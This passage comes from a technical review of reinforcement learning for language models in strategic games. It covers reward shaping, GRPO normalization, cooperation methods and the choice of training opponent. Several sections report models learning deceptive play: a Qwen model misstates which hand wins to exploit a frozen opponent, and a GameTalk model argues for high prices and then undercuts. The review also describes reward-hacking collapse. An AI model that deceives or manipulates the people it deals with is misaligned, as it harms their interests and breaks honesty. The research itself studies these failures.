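| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
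| *Greedy play* | *1* | *82.5* | *27.5* |
| *Fully cooperative play* | *3* | *127.5* | *50* |

Without the alignment term, every run became greedy, even though the models still trained against a buffer of their own past versions. The group baseline, which compares games with the same chance events, mattered only in Trust-and-Split. The prisoner's dilemma has no chance events, so the baseline makes no difference there. In Trust-and-Split, ten coins are worth 100 points to one player and 10 to the other, so without the baseline a lucky hand can look like good play. The alignment term probably makes this problem worse, because it multiplies the two players' advantages and one player's good luck is the other's bad luck. In Split No-Comm, the items always have the same total value to both players, so chance never favors one over the other.

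If β, which sets the strength of the alignment term, is too small, the models become greedy. If it is too large, they can increase the term by making their own results worse, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues tried three values and chose the smallest that reliably prevented greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

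The evidence for successful training comes only from Qwen2.5, so it is unclear how well the method works on other models. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs failed. After about 400 steps, the model's output became increasingly random and then malformed. Tuning the settings for Olmo might fix this.

An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat roughly did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not cooperate reliably in the two splitting games. The trained models' reciprocity worked against new learners. A model trained to earn as much as possible against a frozen Advantage Alignment player learned to cooperate with it.

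### Moral terms in the reward

Researchers can also encourage cooperation by changing the reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector scores 4 instead of 5. They compared four rewards: the model's own payoff, the sum of both players' payoffs ("utilitarian"), a penalty of 3 for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated ("deontological"), and the model's own payoff combined with that penalty.

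Another option is inequity aversion, which reduces an agent's reward whenever another agent earns more or less than it does. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses it as a comparison method for agents that are not language models.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but make models easier to exploit. Both effects depend on the reward. The table shows the reward each rule gives a player for one move against an opponent that always cooperates or always defects. The inequity-averse reward here is the player's own payoff minus half the difference between the two players' payoffs.

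| Reward | Against a cooperator: cooperate / defect | Against a defector: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Sum of payoffs | 6 / 4 | 4 / 2 |
| Penalty alone | 0 / −3 | 0 / 0 |
| Own payoff and penalty | 3 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Inequity-averse | 3 / 2 | −2 / 1 |

Only the joint-payoff reward favors cooperating with a player who always defects. Own payoff combined with the penalty, and the inequity-averse reward, both favor cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors, much like tit-for-tat. The penalty alone discourages defecting against cooperators but favors neither move against a defector.

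The experiments partly match these calculations. After training on the sum, the model cooperated almost regardless of its opponent's last move, so a constant defector would score 4 points per round and leave it with 0. Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models only against random opponents, but the losses of Piche and colleagues' summed-reward models show that such exploitation does happen.

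The model trained on the penalty alone almost never defected against a cooperator. During training it also tended to cooperate in general, but in later tests it mostly defected after its opponent did. That would limit its losses to a selfish opponent, but the reward did not encourage it, so another training run or model might behave differently. The model trained on both payoff and penalty also learned not to defect against cooperators.

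When rewarded with its own payoff, the model learned to defect against a tit-for-tat training opponent. Tennant and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium, although over a long game against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 3 points per round and constant defection earns little more than 1. The training probably rewarded each move only for its immediate payoff. Garcia Segura and colleagues, who used the same software library, note that its standard version treats every reply as a separate episode, so they had to write their own version for repeated games.

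It is also doubtful that the model trained on the sum learned to value the joint payoff. It kept cooperating in a test game where each player gets 4 for mutual defection and only 1 for mutual cooperation. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two action labels used in training, the trained models' behavior changed, which suggests the models had partly learned to prefer a particular word. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the moral principle generalizes. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that a 27-billion-parameter model scored about 11 percentage points lower on a test of ethical judgment after moral training.

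The penalty is easier to apply than the sum or Advantage Alignment in that it requires only the opponent's last move, not its payoffs. But someone has to define what counts as defection in each game. That is simple with two actions and harder in Trust-and-Split, where a player can lie, claim too many coins or both. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* lists simplicity and lack of flexibility among the weaknesses of such handwritten rewards.

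An inequity-aversion penalty can even discourage cooperation if it is applied after each round. An honest round of Trust-and-Split ends 100 to 0. Subtracting half the difference from each player's payoff leaves 50 and −50, an average of 0. A greedy round ends 50 to 5, which becomes 27.5 and −17.5, an average of 5. The reward therefore favors greed, although honest players would earn almost twice as much over the whole game. Applying the penalty to total payoffs at the end of the game would largely avoid this, because each player has the winning hand about half the time.

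## Extra reward terms: when shaping changes play and when it cancels out

The inequity-aversion penalty is an example of reward shaping, which adds terms to a game's payoff to steer learning. That penalty changed which strategy scored best. Other added terms cannot do this, and some cancel out of the weight update, so they have no effect on training.

### Shaping that leaves the best strategy unchanged

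In a well-known early failure, a program learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for moving toward its goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of bonus that rules out such loops. The designer gives every state *s* of the game a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can be any rough guess at how promising the state is. A move from *s* to the next state *s*′ then earns an extra

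*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, a player who circles back to an earlier state loses exactly what it gained on the way. Ng and colleagues proved that this bonus leaves the optimal policies of a single learner unchanged, and that any other added bonus can change them in some environment.

The proof is short if γ = 1 and a finished game has a potential of zero. Over a game with states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

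[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [0 − Φ(last state)] = −Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential except the starting state's is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. All ways of playing from the same start therefore lose the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to several players. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, shaping shifts all of a player's possible returns by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀). Each player's best responses therefore stay the same, and so do the game's Nash equilibria. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) showed that in general-sum games only the potential-based form guarantees this.

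Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two simple learners in a game where the first player chooses between a safe path, which pays 9, and a risky one. On the risky path, the players earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't.

| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The players earned 10 in 72% of games |
| Potential that favors matching | The players earned 10 in 100% of games |
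| Potential that favors mismatching | The players settled on the safe path |
| Bonus of 30 for mismatching, not potential-based | The players settled on mismatching |

The misleading potential lowered the players' score by 1 point, but it could not make them settle on mismatching, which is not an equilibrium. The plain bonus could make them settle on it because the bonus outweighed the 10 points they lost by mismatching.

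Most of the extra terms in earlier sections, including the consistency points in the four-part bargaining reward, are not potential-based. Rewarding both players with their joint payoff even turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game whose only equilibrium is mutual cooperation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that this may be sensible, but that researchers should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it.

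### Why potential-based terms vanish in a GRPO group

Suppose a buyer's potential is the surplus share that the seller's current offer would give the buyer. Every game in a GRPO group starts with the same opening offer, worth a share of 0.1, so shaping subtracts 0.1 from each game's total reward. Four games that end with shares of 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 get rewards of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1. The group average falls from 0.3 to 0.2, but each game is as far from the average as before, so the update is the same as without shaping.

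The potential matters only when turns get separate credit. The table follows one of the games that ended with a share of 0.3.

| Buyer's turn | Offer before | Offer after | Extra reward | Game reward | Total from this turn on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 3 (accepts) | 0.3 | Game over | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Without shaping, all three turns would get a total of 0.3, but shaping gives more credit to the turn that improved the seller's offer than to the one that made it worse. The total from any turn onward is the final result minus the potential at that turn, so the potential acts as a baseline that depends on the situation. A potential that predicts results well can reduce noise, but it does not change what the model learns on average.

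### A shared penalty also cancels

The same arithmetic applies to any term that is the same for every attempt in a group. In the table, four attempts earn payoffs of 4, 3, 3 and 2. The advantages are differences from the group average, before any division by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Payoff | Advantage | Reward after a shared penalty of 2 | Advantage | Reward after a penalty of 3 on attempt 1 only | Advantage |
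|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1 | 2 | +1 | 1 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | +0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | +0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −0.25 |

The shared penalty halves or eliminates the rewards but leaves every advantage unchanged. The individual penalty makes the first attempt's moves less likely.

This raises a problem for SEPO, which Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, designed to penalize three kinds of harmful play. They trained Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B on five games, after a warm start by imitation, with the objective

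*J* = *u* − λₑ*e* − λ꜀*c* − λₓ*x*

- *u* is the model's payoff.
- *e* estimates exploitability as the amount that adversarial opponents earn beyond a fair payoff.
- *c* is the rate at which the model joins a willing partner in harmful coordination, such as keeping bids low in an auction.
- *x* is the cost to others or to the players as a group, such as the fraction of negotiations that break down.

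The λ values are weights. In Kuhn poker, λₑ is 1.5 and the other two are zero, since players can't collude in a zero-sum game. In negotiation training, the weights are 3, 2 and 1.8.

Three pools of scripted opponents supply the measurements.

| Pool | Measures | Kuhn poker | Negotiation over several items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Payoff | A near-equilibrium player, a tight one and a loose one | A fair player, a tit-for-tat player and one that concedes |
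| Exploit | Exploitability | A near-equilibrium player and one that always bets | One that demands everything and one that demands all of its two most valuable items |
| Collusive | Collusion | None | A fair player |

Arumugam and colleagues warn that using a strategy in more than one pool sends conflicting signals and cancels the safety effect. But two strategies, the near-equilibrium poker player and the fair negotiator, each appear in two pools.

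### Did SEPO's penalties reach the update?

The printed algorithm estimates one total penalty for each training opponent and subtracts it from the reward in every round of every attempt. It then subtracts the average reward over all attempts in the same round. If two attempts earn 5 and 3 in a round and the penalty is 2, their rewards become 3 and 1. With or without the penalty, the first is 1 above the average and the second is 1 below it, so the penalty cancels out.

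Arumugam and colleagues recognize that a shared penalty cancels when the program compares whole games. They argue that comparing single rounds solves this because payoffs differ from round to round, but the penalty is still the same for all attempts within a round. They also write that the program calculates exploitability separately for each attempt, against a newly drawn opponent. This contradicts both the algorithm and the text beside the reward formula, which describes the penalties as shared. The appendix repeats the claim that the calculation is separate, but according to its settings table, the program updates the penalties only every five steps or after a large change in the model, which fits a shared estimate better. The text alone doesn't show which version produced the results, and the researchers promise to release the code upon publication.

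Estimating exploitability separately for each attempt might not help either. All attempts in a group come from the same weights, so they share the same true exploitability. If the estimates come from side games, they differ only by luck, which is unrelated to the moves the update reinforces. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation can magnify such noise to the size of a real signal. The penalty has to depend on the attempt's own moves to be useful, for example on how much an adversary wins in that same game. In Kuhn poker, this would amount to ordinary payoff training with the adversary among the opponents, because the model loses whatever the adversary wins.

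The number of attempts per opponent also matters; it is two in the main text and four in the appendix. With two, normalization gives the better attempt +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that only the sign of the difference then affects the advantages. If the payoffs are 3 and 2, a penalty of 0.9 on the better attempt leaves the advantages unchanged, while a penalty of 1.1 reverses them.

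One experiment in the appendix compares the two kinds of normalization in the prisoner's dilemma. The exploitability estimate stayed at 0.33 ± 0.02 when the program compared whole games and reached 0.312 ± 0.011 when it compared rounds, a difference within the stated margins. The study includes no run trained on payoff alone, so its results don't show what the penalties added.

### SEPO's results in poker and negotiation

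The table shows the results for Kuhn poker.

| Model | Stage | Payoff per hand | Estimated exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Original | −0.256 | 0.211 |
| Gemma | After imitation | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma | After SEPO | 0.249 | 0.000 |
| Qwen | Original | 0.033 | 0.705 |
| Qwen | After imitation | −0.113 | 0.347 |
| Qwen | SEPO, step 75 | −0.267 | 0.000 |
| Qwen | SEPO, final | 0.031 | 0.847 |

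Gemma had reached zero before reinforcement learning began, and the training then raised its payoff. Qwen reached zero only at an intermediate checkpoint. At that checkpoint it lost chips to its training opponents, although the original model had won slightly against them. Qwen was more exploitable at the end of training than at the start.

An exploitability estimate of zero also doesn't show that a player has reached equilibrium, because the estimate covers only two opponents. A player who always calls with the queen loses nothing extra to a near-equilibrium player and beats one that always bets, but would lose chips to an opponent who never bluffs. The paper's combined safety score is even harder to interpret. With zero exploitability and the other two weights at zero, the score should have the same sign as the payoff, but Gemma's final score is −0.379.

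In negotiation over several items, Gemma's payoff rose from 6.04 to 10.93. Its estimated exploitability rose from 0.06 to 6.03 after imitation, then fell to 0.14 after SEPO. When Qwen negotiated over how to divide ten points, its payoff rose from 1.08 to 2.17 and its exploitability fell from 1.5 to zero.

In the main text, Arumugam and colleagues give each model's results only for the version of negotiation that suited it. On the other version, Gemma's exploitability rose from 0 to 2 and Qwen's from 0.78 to 2.86. Across all ten combinations of model and game, they report that exploitability ended lower than the original model's in five, higher in four and unchanged in one.

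Payoff training could have produced the improvements without any penalty. In the ten-point game, for example, a player who always demands eight is in both the training and exploit pools. The model can earn points from this player only by demanding two or less, so the payoff alone rewards the right response.

### Format rewards and other small terms

Normalization can also magnify a small reward term, which explains why minor format rewards can be so effective. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and an invalid reply subtracts another 0.1. The table compares a group of attempts that includes two wins with a group in which every attempt loses. In each group, only the last attempt contains an invalid reply.

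| Group | Rewards | Normalized advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 1, 1, −1, −1.1 | 1.00, 1.00, −0.95, −1.05 |
| No wins | −1, −1, −1, −1.1 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

The penalty barely matters in the group with wins, but it determines the whole update in the other group, where a penalty of 0.01 would have the same effect. This suits early training, when a model loses nearly every game and first has to learn to make legal moves. Once all replies are valid, the penalty is the same for every attempt and no longer affects the update.

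SEPO handles invalid replies differently. When a reply contains no readable move, which happens in 3% to 9% of rounds, the program prompts the model for its final action and picks the valid action to which the model assigns the highest probability. This lets the game continue, but training does less to correct the model's format.

The same magnification can ruin training if the small term rewards the wrong thing. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained models on single-player household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment. Completing a task earned 10 points. At each step, the model also predicted what it would see next and earned a small reward if its prediction was more accurate than the last one. These rewards had the same difference form as potential-based shaping and could add at most 0.1 to a task's total reward.

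However, the program normalized the rewards of single steps rather than whole tasks. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the differences between steps came from the prediction rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation turned these differences into large advantages. Every ALFWorld run that kept this setup collapsed, and the model made nearly perfect predictions but completed almost no tasks. Reducing the prediction reward to a tenth did not help, but removing the division restored performance to the level reached without the extra reward. The theorem of Ng and colleagues did not apply to these runs, because the potential depended on the model's own predictions and not only on the state.

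Adding rewards before normalizing can also hide differences between them. Suppose one of two attempts earns nothing and the other earns 1 point. Their advantages are −1 and +1, and they stay the same if the better attempt earns points for two goals instead of one. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −2 and +2 in the second case. But separate normalization also gives a trivial or noisy term the same scale as an important one, so the designer still has to choose the weights carefully.

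### GameTalk: rewarding prediction and influence

*GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) adds rewards for how a model deals with its opponent. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a frozen model of the same kind in games where the players talk before they act. They defined three signals.

| Signal | Definition |
|---|---|
| Prediction | −KL between the opponent's action probabilities and the model's forecast of them, so zero is perfect |
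| Response | The model's expected payoff if its forecast is right, scaled from 0 for the worst possible strategy to 1 for the best |
| Influence | The highest expected payoff that any strategy could earn against the opponent's actual probabilities |

The program obtains the probabilities by asking both models during the conversation, without letting them reason first, so the signals are approximate.

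The tests used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the trained model could not play paper. Suppose a win is worth 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0, and the opponent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. The model's best choice is rock, which earns an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0, so the influence signal is 1.0. If the model persuades the opponent in conversation to play scissors 60% of the time and rock only 20%, playing rock earns an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4. The signal rises to 1.4 even if the model then plays scissors.

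Conchello Vendrell and colleagues trained with GRPO and compared these versions:

| Training | Wins | Draws | Losses | Prediction signal | Influence signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 33.6% | 49.1% | −0.77 | 1.18 |
| Game reward | 41.7% | 26.9% | 31.4% | −0.81 | 1.15 |
| Game reward and prediction | 21.2% | 35.3% | 43.5% | −0.71 | 1.22 |
| Game reward and influence | 56.1% | 28.1% | 15.8% | −0.85 | 1.50 |
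| Game reward, influence and natural language | 56.9% | 26.1% | 17.1% | −0.95 | 1.55 |

The prediction reward made forecasts slightly more accurate but removed most of the gain in wins. A likely reason is that the model gets the reward for a correct forecast even when it loses. The researchers had planned to add a reward for the response signal but abandoned the plan after this result.

The influence reward is closer to the game's goal because it measures the most the model could win. Its weight was 10, so raising the signal from 1.15 to 1.50 added 3.5 points to the reward, more than the difference between a win and a loss in the example above. The model was therefore training largely to influence its opponent, which made its language terse and unnatural. A small bonus from a language-model judge improved its style without clearly reducing its wins.

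Conchello Vendrell and colleagues then used the influence and style rewards in two more games. The strongest results came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. In a pricing game where perfect cooperation scores 0.5 and capturing the whole market scores 1, the DPO model scored 0.44, up from −0.12. It did this by arguing for high prices and then undercutting its opponent. The researchers did not train a version without the influence reward in this game, so this deception could equally have come from the ordinary payoff, which also rewards successful undercutting.

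### Loyal Agents: a penalty for each revealing reply

A negotiator who works for someone else often knows facts that would help the other side, such as a tenant's maximum rent. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained models to protect such facts on behalf of the person they represent, called the principal. The reward for a reply is

*R* = *U* − 0.5 × *L*

*U* measures progress on the principal's task, from 0 to 1. *L* is the fraction of the private facts, weighted by sensitivity, that an opponent can infer from the reply. A frozen model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the opponent and tries to infer the private facts from the conversation alone. Another model grades its guesses.

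The penalty does not cancel in a GRPO group because it depends on what each reply reveals. Its weight of 0.5 also keeps the model from learning to say nothing, since a reply that achieves the task but reveals everything scores 0.5, while a silent one scores 0. A reply that achieves the task and reveals half of the weighted facts scores 0.75, more than the 0.67 for a reply that reveals nothing but makes less progress.

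The table shows averages over three training runs per model, in percent.

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Task progress before | Task progress after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 19.0 | 52.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | 5.6 | 58.1 | 62.8 |
| Marin-8B | 56.6 | 13.0 | 51.5 | 62.5 |

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% and GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3%. Instructing a model to be loyal worked less reliably than training. The instruction reduced Llama's leakage to 19.3% but barely changed Marin's.

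The opponent's guesses were an important part of the reward. When Huang and colleagues instead had the judge compare each reply directly with the list of private facts, leakage after training was 22.6 percentage points higher. The tested Qwen and Llama models also kept most of their improvement against Claude Haiku 4.5, an opponent they had not met in training. But the leakage scores cover single replies, so they do not measure how much an opponent could piece together over a long negotiation or whether the principal gets a better deal.

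A model could also protect a secret by lying about it. Huang and colleagues checked for this by examining 500 replies from each model before and after training. At most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and training changed the rate little.

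## Whom the model plays against in training

The reward for a move depends on how the opponent responds, so changing the training opponent changes what the model learns even if the reward formula stays the same. The table shows the usual choices of opponent.

| Training opponent | What earns reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | Legal moves and simple threats that nobody answers | Winning says little about the quality of play |
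| Frozen model | The best response to that model, including its particular mistakes | Other opponents may not make the same mistakes |
| Current self | Whatever beats the latest version's habits, or profits from them | Old weaknesses can return unnoticed |
| Pool of past selves | Play that works against many versions | All versions descend from one model and may share blind spots |
| Another learner | Moves that pay now and, over a longer horizon, moves that steer the other's learning | The value of every move keeps changing |

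### Why the best response can be a poor strategy

Suppose a frozen seller asks for $90 and lowers the price by $10 after each refusal until it reaches its cost of $60. A buyer with a budget of $100 should refuse three times and pay $60, for a gain of $40. The same strategy earns nothing against a seller that also starts at $90 and drops to $80 but leaves after the second refusal, whereas accepting $80 would have gained $20. Training against the first seller alone rewards patience and never exposes the buyer to the risk of losing the deal.

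Self-play avoids training against a fixed opponent, but the model's strategies can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, if one version always plays rock, the next learns to play paper, the one after that learns to play scissors, and the next returns to rock. Each version beats the one before it but is no harder to exploit than the first.

Theory provides a solution for two-player zero-sum games. Suppose that over a long series of games, player 1 earns an average of *v* per game and each player's average regret is at most ε. A player's average regret is the extra amount per game that the best single strategy would have earned over the series.

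- Player 1's low regret means that no strategy could have earned more than *v* + ε against player 2's average play.
- Player 2's low regret means that no strategy could have held player 1 below *v* − ε against player 1's average play, because whatever player 2 gains, player 1 loses.

The value of the game therefore lies within ε of *v*, and each player's average strategy has an exploitability of at most 2ε. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, the average over all versions is an even mix of the three moves, which is the equilibrium.

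The second step fails in a general-sum game, because player 2's low regret shows only that player 2 did well for itself, not how badly player 1 might do against someone else. Even in zero-sum games, the result applies to the average of all versions, but researchers normally keep the last one. The result also assumes low regret, which the policy-gradient methods used on language models do not guarantee.

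Garcia Segura and colleagues found an example of the general-sum problem when they trained pairs of Gemma models, each on its own payoff, in the stag hunt. In this game, two players who both hunt a stag earn about 4 points each, but a player can safely hunt a hare alone. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. In 90% of runs the pair settled on hares, for about 1 point each, and further training of the same kind did not reward either model for switching to stag on its own.

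Self-play can still help without a guarantee. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had a language model negotiate with itself over a pool of items, then trained it to imitate the conversations that scored well, and repeated this for several rounds. They could make the game cooperative, competitive or a mixture by changing the rules. In the cooperative and mixed versions, the model's scores rose many times over, and it did better with human partners. Much of the improvement may have been in basic competence. As Piche and colleagues note, Liao and colleagues found that models of up to 70 billion parameters struggled to follow instructions when bargaining over several items for several rounds.

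### SPIRAL's four training opponents

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against a random player and against two frozen models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player collapsed. Training against the frozen models helped at first, but progress then levelled off. Self-play did best on average across games and reasoning tests.

The researchers attribute the plateau to exploitation, since the model gains little by learning anything else once it has found a way to beat a fixed opponent. They cite the win rates in the table as evidence.

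| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Self-play: wins against its own version 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The win rate against Gemini could have risen from 0% to 62.5% because the model learned to exploit Gemini or because it got better at the games in general, so the rise does not establish exploitation. Part of it probably comes from learning to take legal turns. The better evidence for exploitation is that self-play did better on the other tests.

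The self-play column is even harder to interpret. A model that plays an exact copy of itself wins half of its decisive games by construction, however well it plays. Against a slightly older version, a result near 50% shows that the two are evenly matched, which is the purpose of self-play, but it does not show that either improved.

Small margins could still add up. If a model beat its 16-step-old version 51.7% of the time at each of 24 stages, and skill gains added up as they do in chess ratings, the final version would beat the first about 84% of the time. But it takes around 10,000 games to distinguish 51% from 50% reliably, and the rock-paper-scissors cycle shows that a model can beat each predecessor without improving overall. A match between the last version and the first would be more informative, and a match against an outside player would be even more so.

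A frozen opponent does at least make progress visible, although a model that starts at 0% has no wins to reinforce.

### How strong the opponent should be

Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) varied the opponent's strength more systematically in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*. In their method, SCO-PAL, Qwen2-7B-Instruct first plays each of six games 1,000 times, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Kuhn poker. The opponent was a random player, the model itself or a Monte Carlo tree search program, which chooses moves by simulating how the game might continue and plays better with more simulations. The untrained model won 57% of its games against the random player, 35% against the search program with 5 simulations and 5% against it with 1,000.

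The training program then scored each move by the model's win rate in games containing that move. It labelled a move good if the win rate was above one half and bad otherwise. The model first learned to imitate the good moves, then trained with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that makes good examples more likely and bad ones less likely.

Self-play produced the best model. Its average win rate against four test opponents rose from 32% to 50%, and its win rate against a 2024 version of GPT-4 rose from 28% to 55%. It still won only 11% of games against the search program with 1,000 simulations.

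Zhang and colleagues attribute self-play's advantage to the training data. When one side is much stronger, it keeps winning in the same few ways, so the games contain fewer different moves. Self-play produced the greatest variety of moves and the most even balance of good and bad ones.

The balance partly results from the labelling rule. Against an opponent that wins 95% of the time, nearly every move falls below the threshold of one half, including the best move available. GRPO would compare each game with the group's average, so a rare win would score well above it. Very strong opponents may therefore be less harmful in online training than this experiment suggests, as long as the model wins occasionally.

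To test whether more data would close the gap, the researchers repeated examples from the games against the weakest search program until there were as many as in the self-play data. The trained model got worse, and its win rate fell by about another three percentage points when they matched the numbers of good and bad moves separately. But repetition adds no new moves and encourages overfitting, so the test mainly shows that repeated examples are no substitute for varied ones.

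The result is also weaker evidence about self-play than the title implies. SCO-PAL collects all its games before it updates the model, so in the main experiment the "self" was a frozen copy of the untrained model. The comparison supports training against an opponent of equal strength, but it does not test whether the opponent should improve along with the learner, which SPIRAL's explanation requires.

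Strong players were more useful to imitate than to play against. The model's win rate rose substantially when it imitated games between two copies of the search program, although imitating the strongest versions helped less than imitating weaker ones.

### What a model learns from a frozen opponent

A model can learn to deceive by training against a frozen opponent. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Trust-and-Split, the coin-sharing game, with its own payoff as the reward. Its opponent was a frozen GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. The smaller model did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit its opponent, and the gap between their rewards kept widening. This pattern held on average across three runs.

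Among other methods, it misstated whose hand was stronger. With scissors against the opponent's rock, for example, it would state that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. The larger model had access to both hands and could have checked the claim, but it used its reasoning for arithmetic and accepted.

The lie gains the liar little. Against an honest opponent that leaves all ten coins to whoever has the winning hand, a greedy but truthful player gets 100 points with the winning hand. With the losing hand it gets 5, because both players claim everything, so it averages 52.5. If it can also persuade the opponent to give up its coins when it has the losing hand, it gets 10 points instead of 5 and averages 55. The lie therefore adds 2.5 points per round for the liar and lowers the opponent's average by 25. Training a model on its own payoff still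 reinforces the lie, because the reward doesn't include the opponent's loss.

Lying had earned nothing in self-play, where greedy opponents ignored the messages. GPT-OSS-120B acted on the messages and could not learn between games to discount them, so the same lie kept working.

The model learned to exploit a frozen GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, after about 150 steps. This was a single run because the opponent's replies cost about $300. Both opponents are models from 2025, and newer models or higher reasoning effort might defeat such a simple trick.

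The opponent's strategy matters more than the fact that it is frozen. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment player, which responds to greedy play by playing greedily, the same payoff training led to cooperation on average over eight runs. In both cases, the reward had no term for honesty or fairness.

### Was GPT-4.1 a good sparring partner?

Bergemann and colleagues say they chose a frozen GPT-4.1 for their haggling experiments to keep rewards stable, guard against degenerate play and give the model being trained a high-quality opponent.

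A frozen opponent removes the noise that a changing one adds, but that was not enough to make the models better bargainers, and their surplus shares ended close to where they started. The buyer in Liu, Chen and colleagues' study also faced a frozen opponent and improved greatly, so a frozen opponent does not by itself prevent progress.

The worry about degenerate play is reasonable, because two models that adapt to each other can settle into bad strategies, as when Piche and colleagues' models all became greedy. But Bergemann and colleagues did not run self-play for comparison, so we cannot tell from their results whether it would have failed here. Self-play would also have made progress harder to see, because the buyer's and seller's surplus shares add up to one. The average utility reward over both seats is therefore half the deal rate, whatever prices the model negotiates.

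GPT-4.1 was a middling bargainer in the researchers' tournament of five models. Ranked by surplus share times deal rate, it came fourth as a buyer and third as a seller. It was also the seller most likely to accept a loss when no good deal existed, doing so in 2.3% of such negotiations on average and in 11.5% of those against OpenAI's o3.

The trained buyers did not learn to exploit that weakness. GPT-4.1 almost never accepted a loss from them at any stage of training. The utility reward did not encourage them to seek such deals, because it could not exceed zero when no good deal existed. The models' results against o3-mini, which they had not played in training, changed in much the same way as their results against GPT-4.1. Overfitting to one opponent therefore does not explain the disappointing outcome, although it could become a problem for a model that learned more.

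Bergemann and colleagues themselves recommend training against several models or earlier checkpoints of the learner in future.

### Keeping past selves in the pool

Training against earlier checkpoints can break the rock-paper-scissors cycle. If a model faces equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, it wins no more often than it loses by always playing the move that beats the latest one.

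In Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment runs, the opponent in each training game was the current model with probability one half and a stored earlier version otherwise. Each stored version takes little space because training changes only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and all versions share the rest of the model.

In Split No-Comm, the game of dividing items without talking, the models averaged 111.4 points per round over three runs with the pool, compared with 82.7 without it. The lower score is almost the same as the 82.5 of two fully greedy players. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In the larger experiment with the pool, two of eight runs became greedy, and at that rate three runs in a row would become greedy only about once in 64 attempts.

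A plausible explanation is that older versions keep cooperation rewarding. If the current model becomes greedier and plays only itself, reciprocity stops earning reward and soon disappears. An older version that still reciprocates continues to reward it. However, the pool did not help in every game. In Trust-and-Split, the average was 42.1 without the pool and 41.3 with it, and the difference in the prisoner's dilemma was also small. The pool also did not produce cooperation without the alignment term.

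SCO-PAL's later rounds also used past versions of the model as opponents. The model trained on games against its untrained self in the first two rounds and against the version from the first round in the third. The first two rounds improved its play, but the third lowered its win rate slightly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

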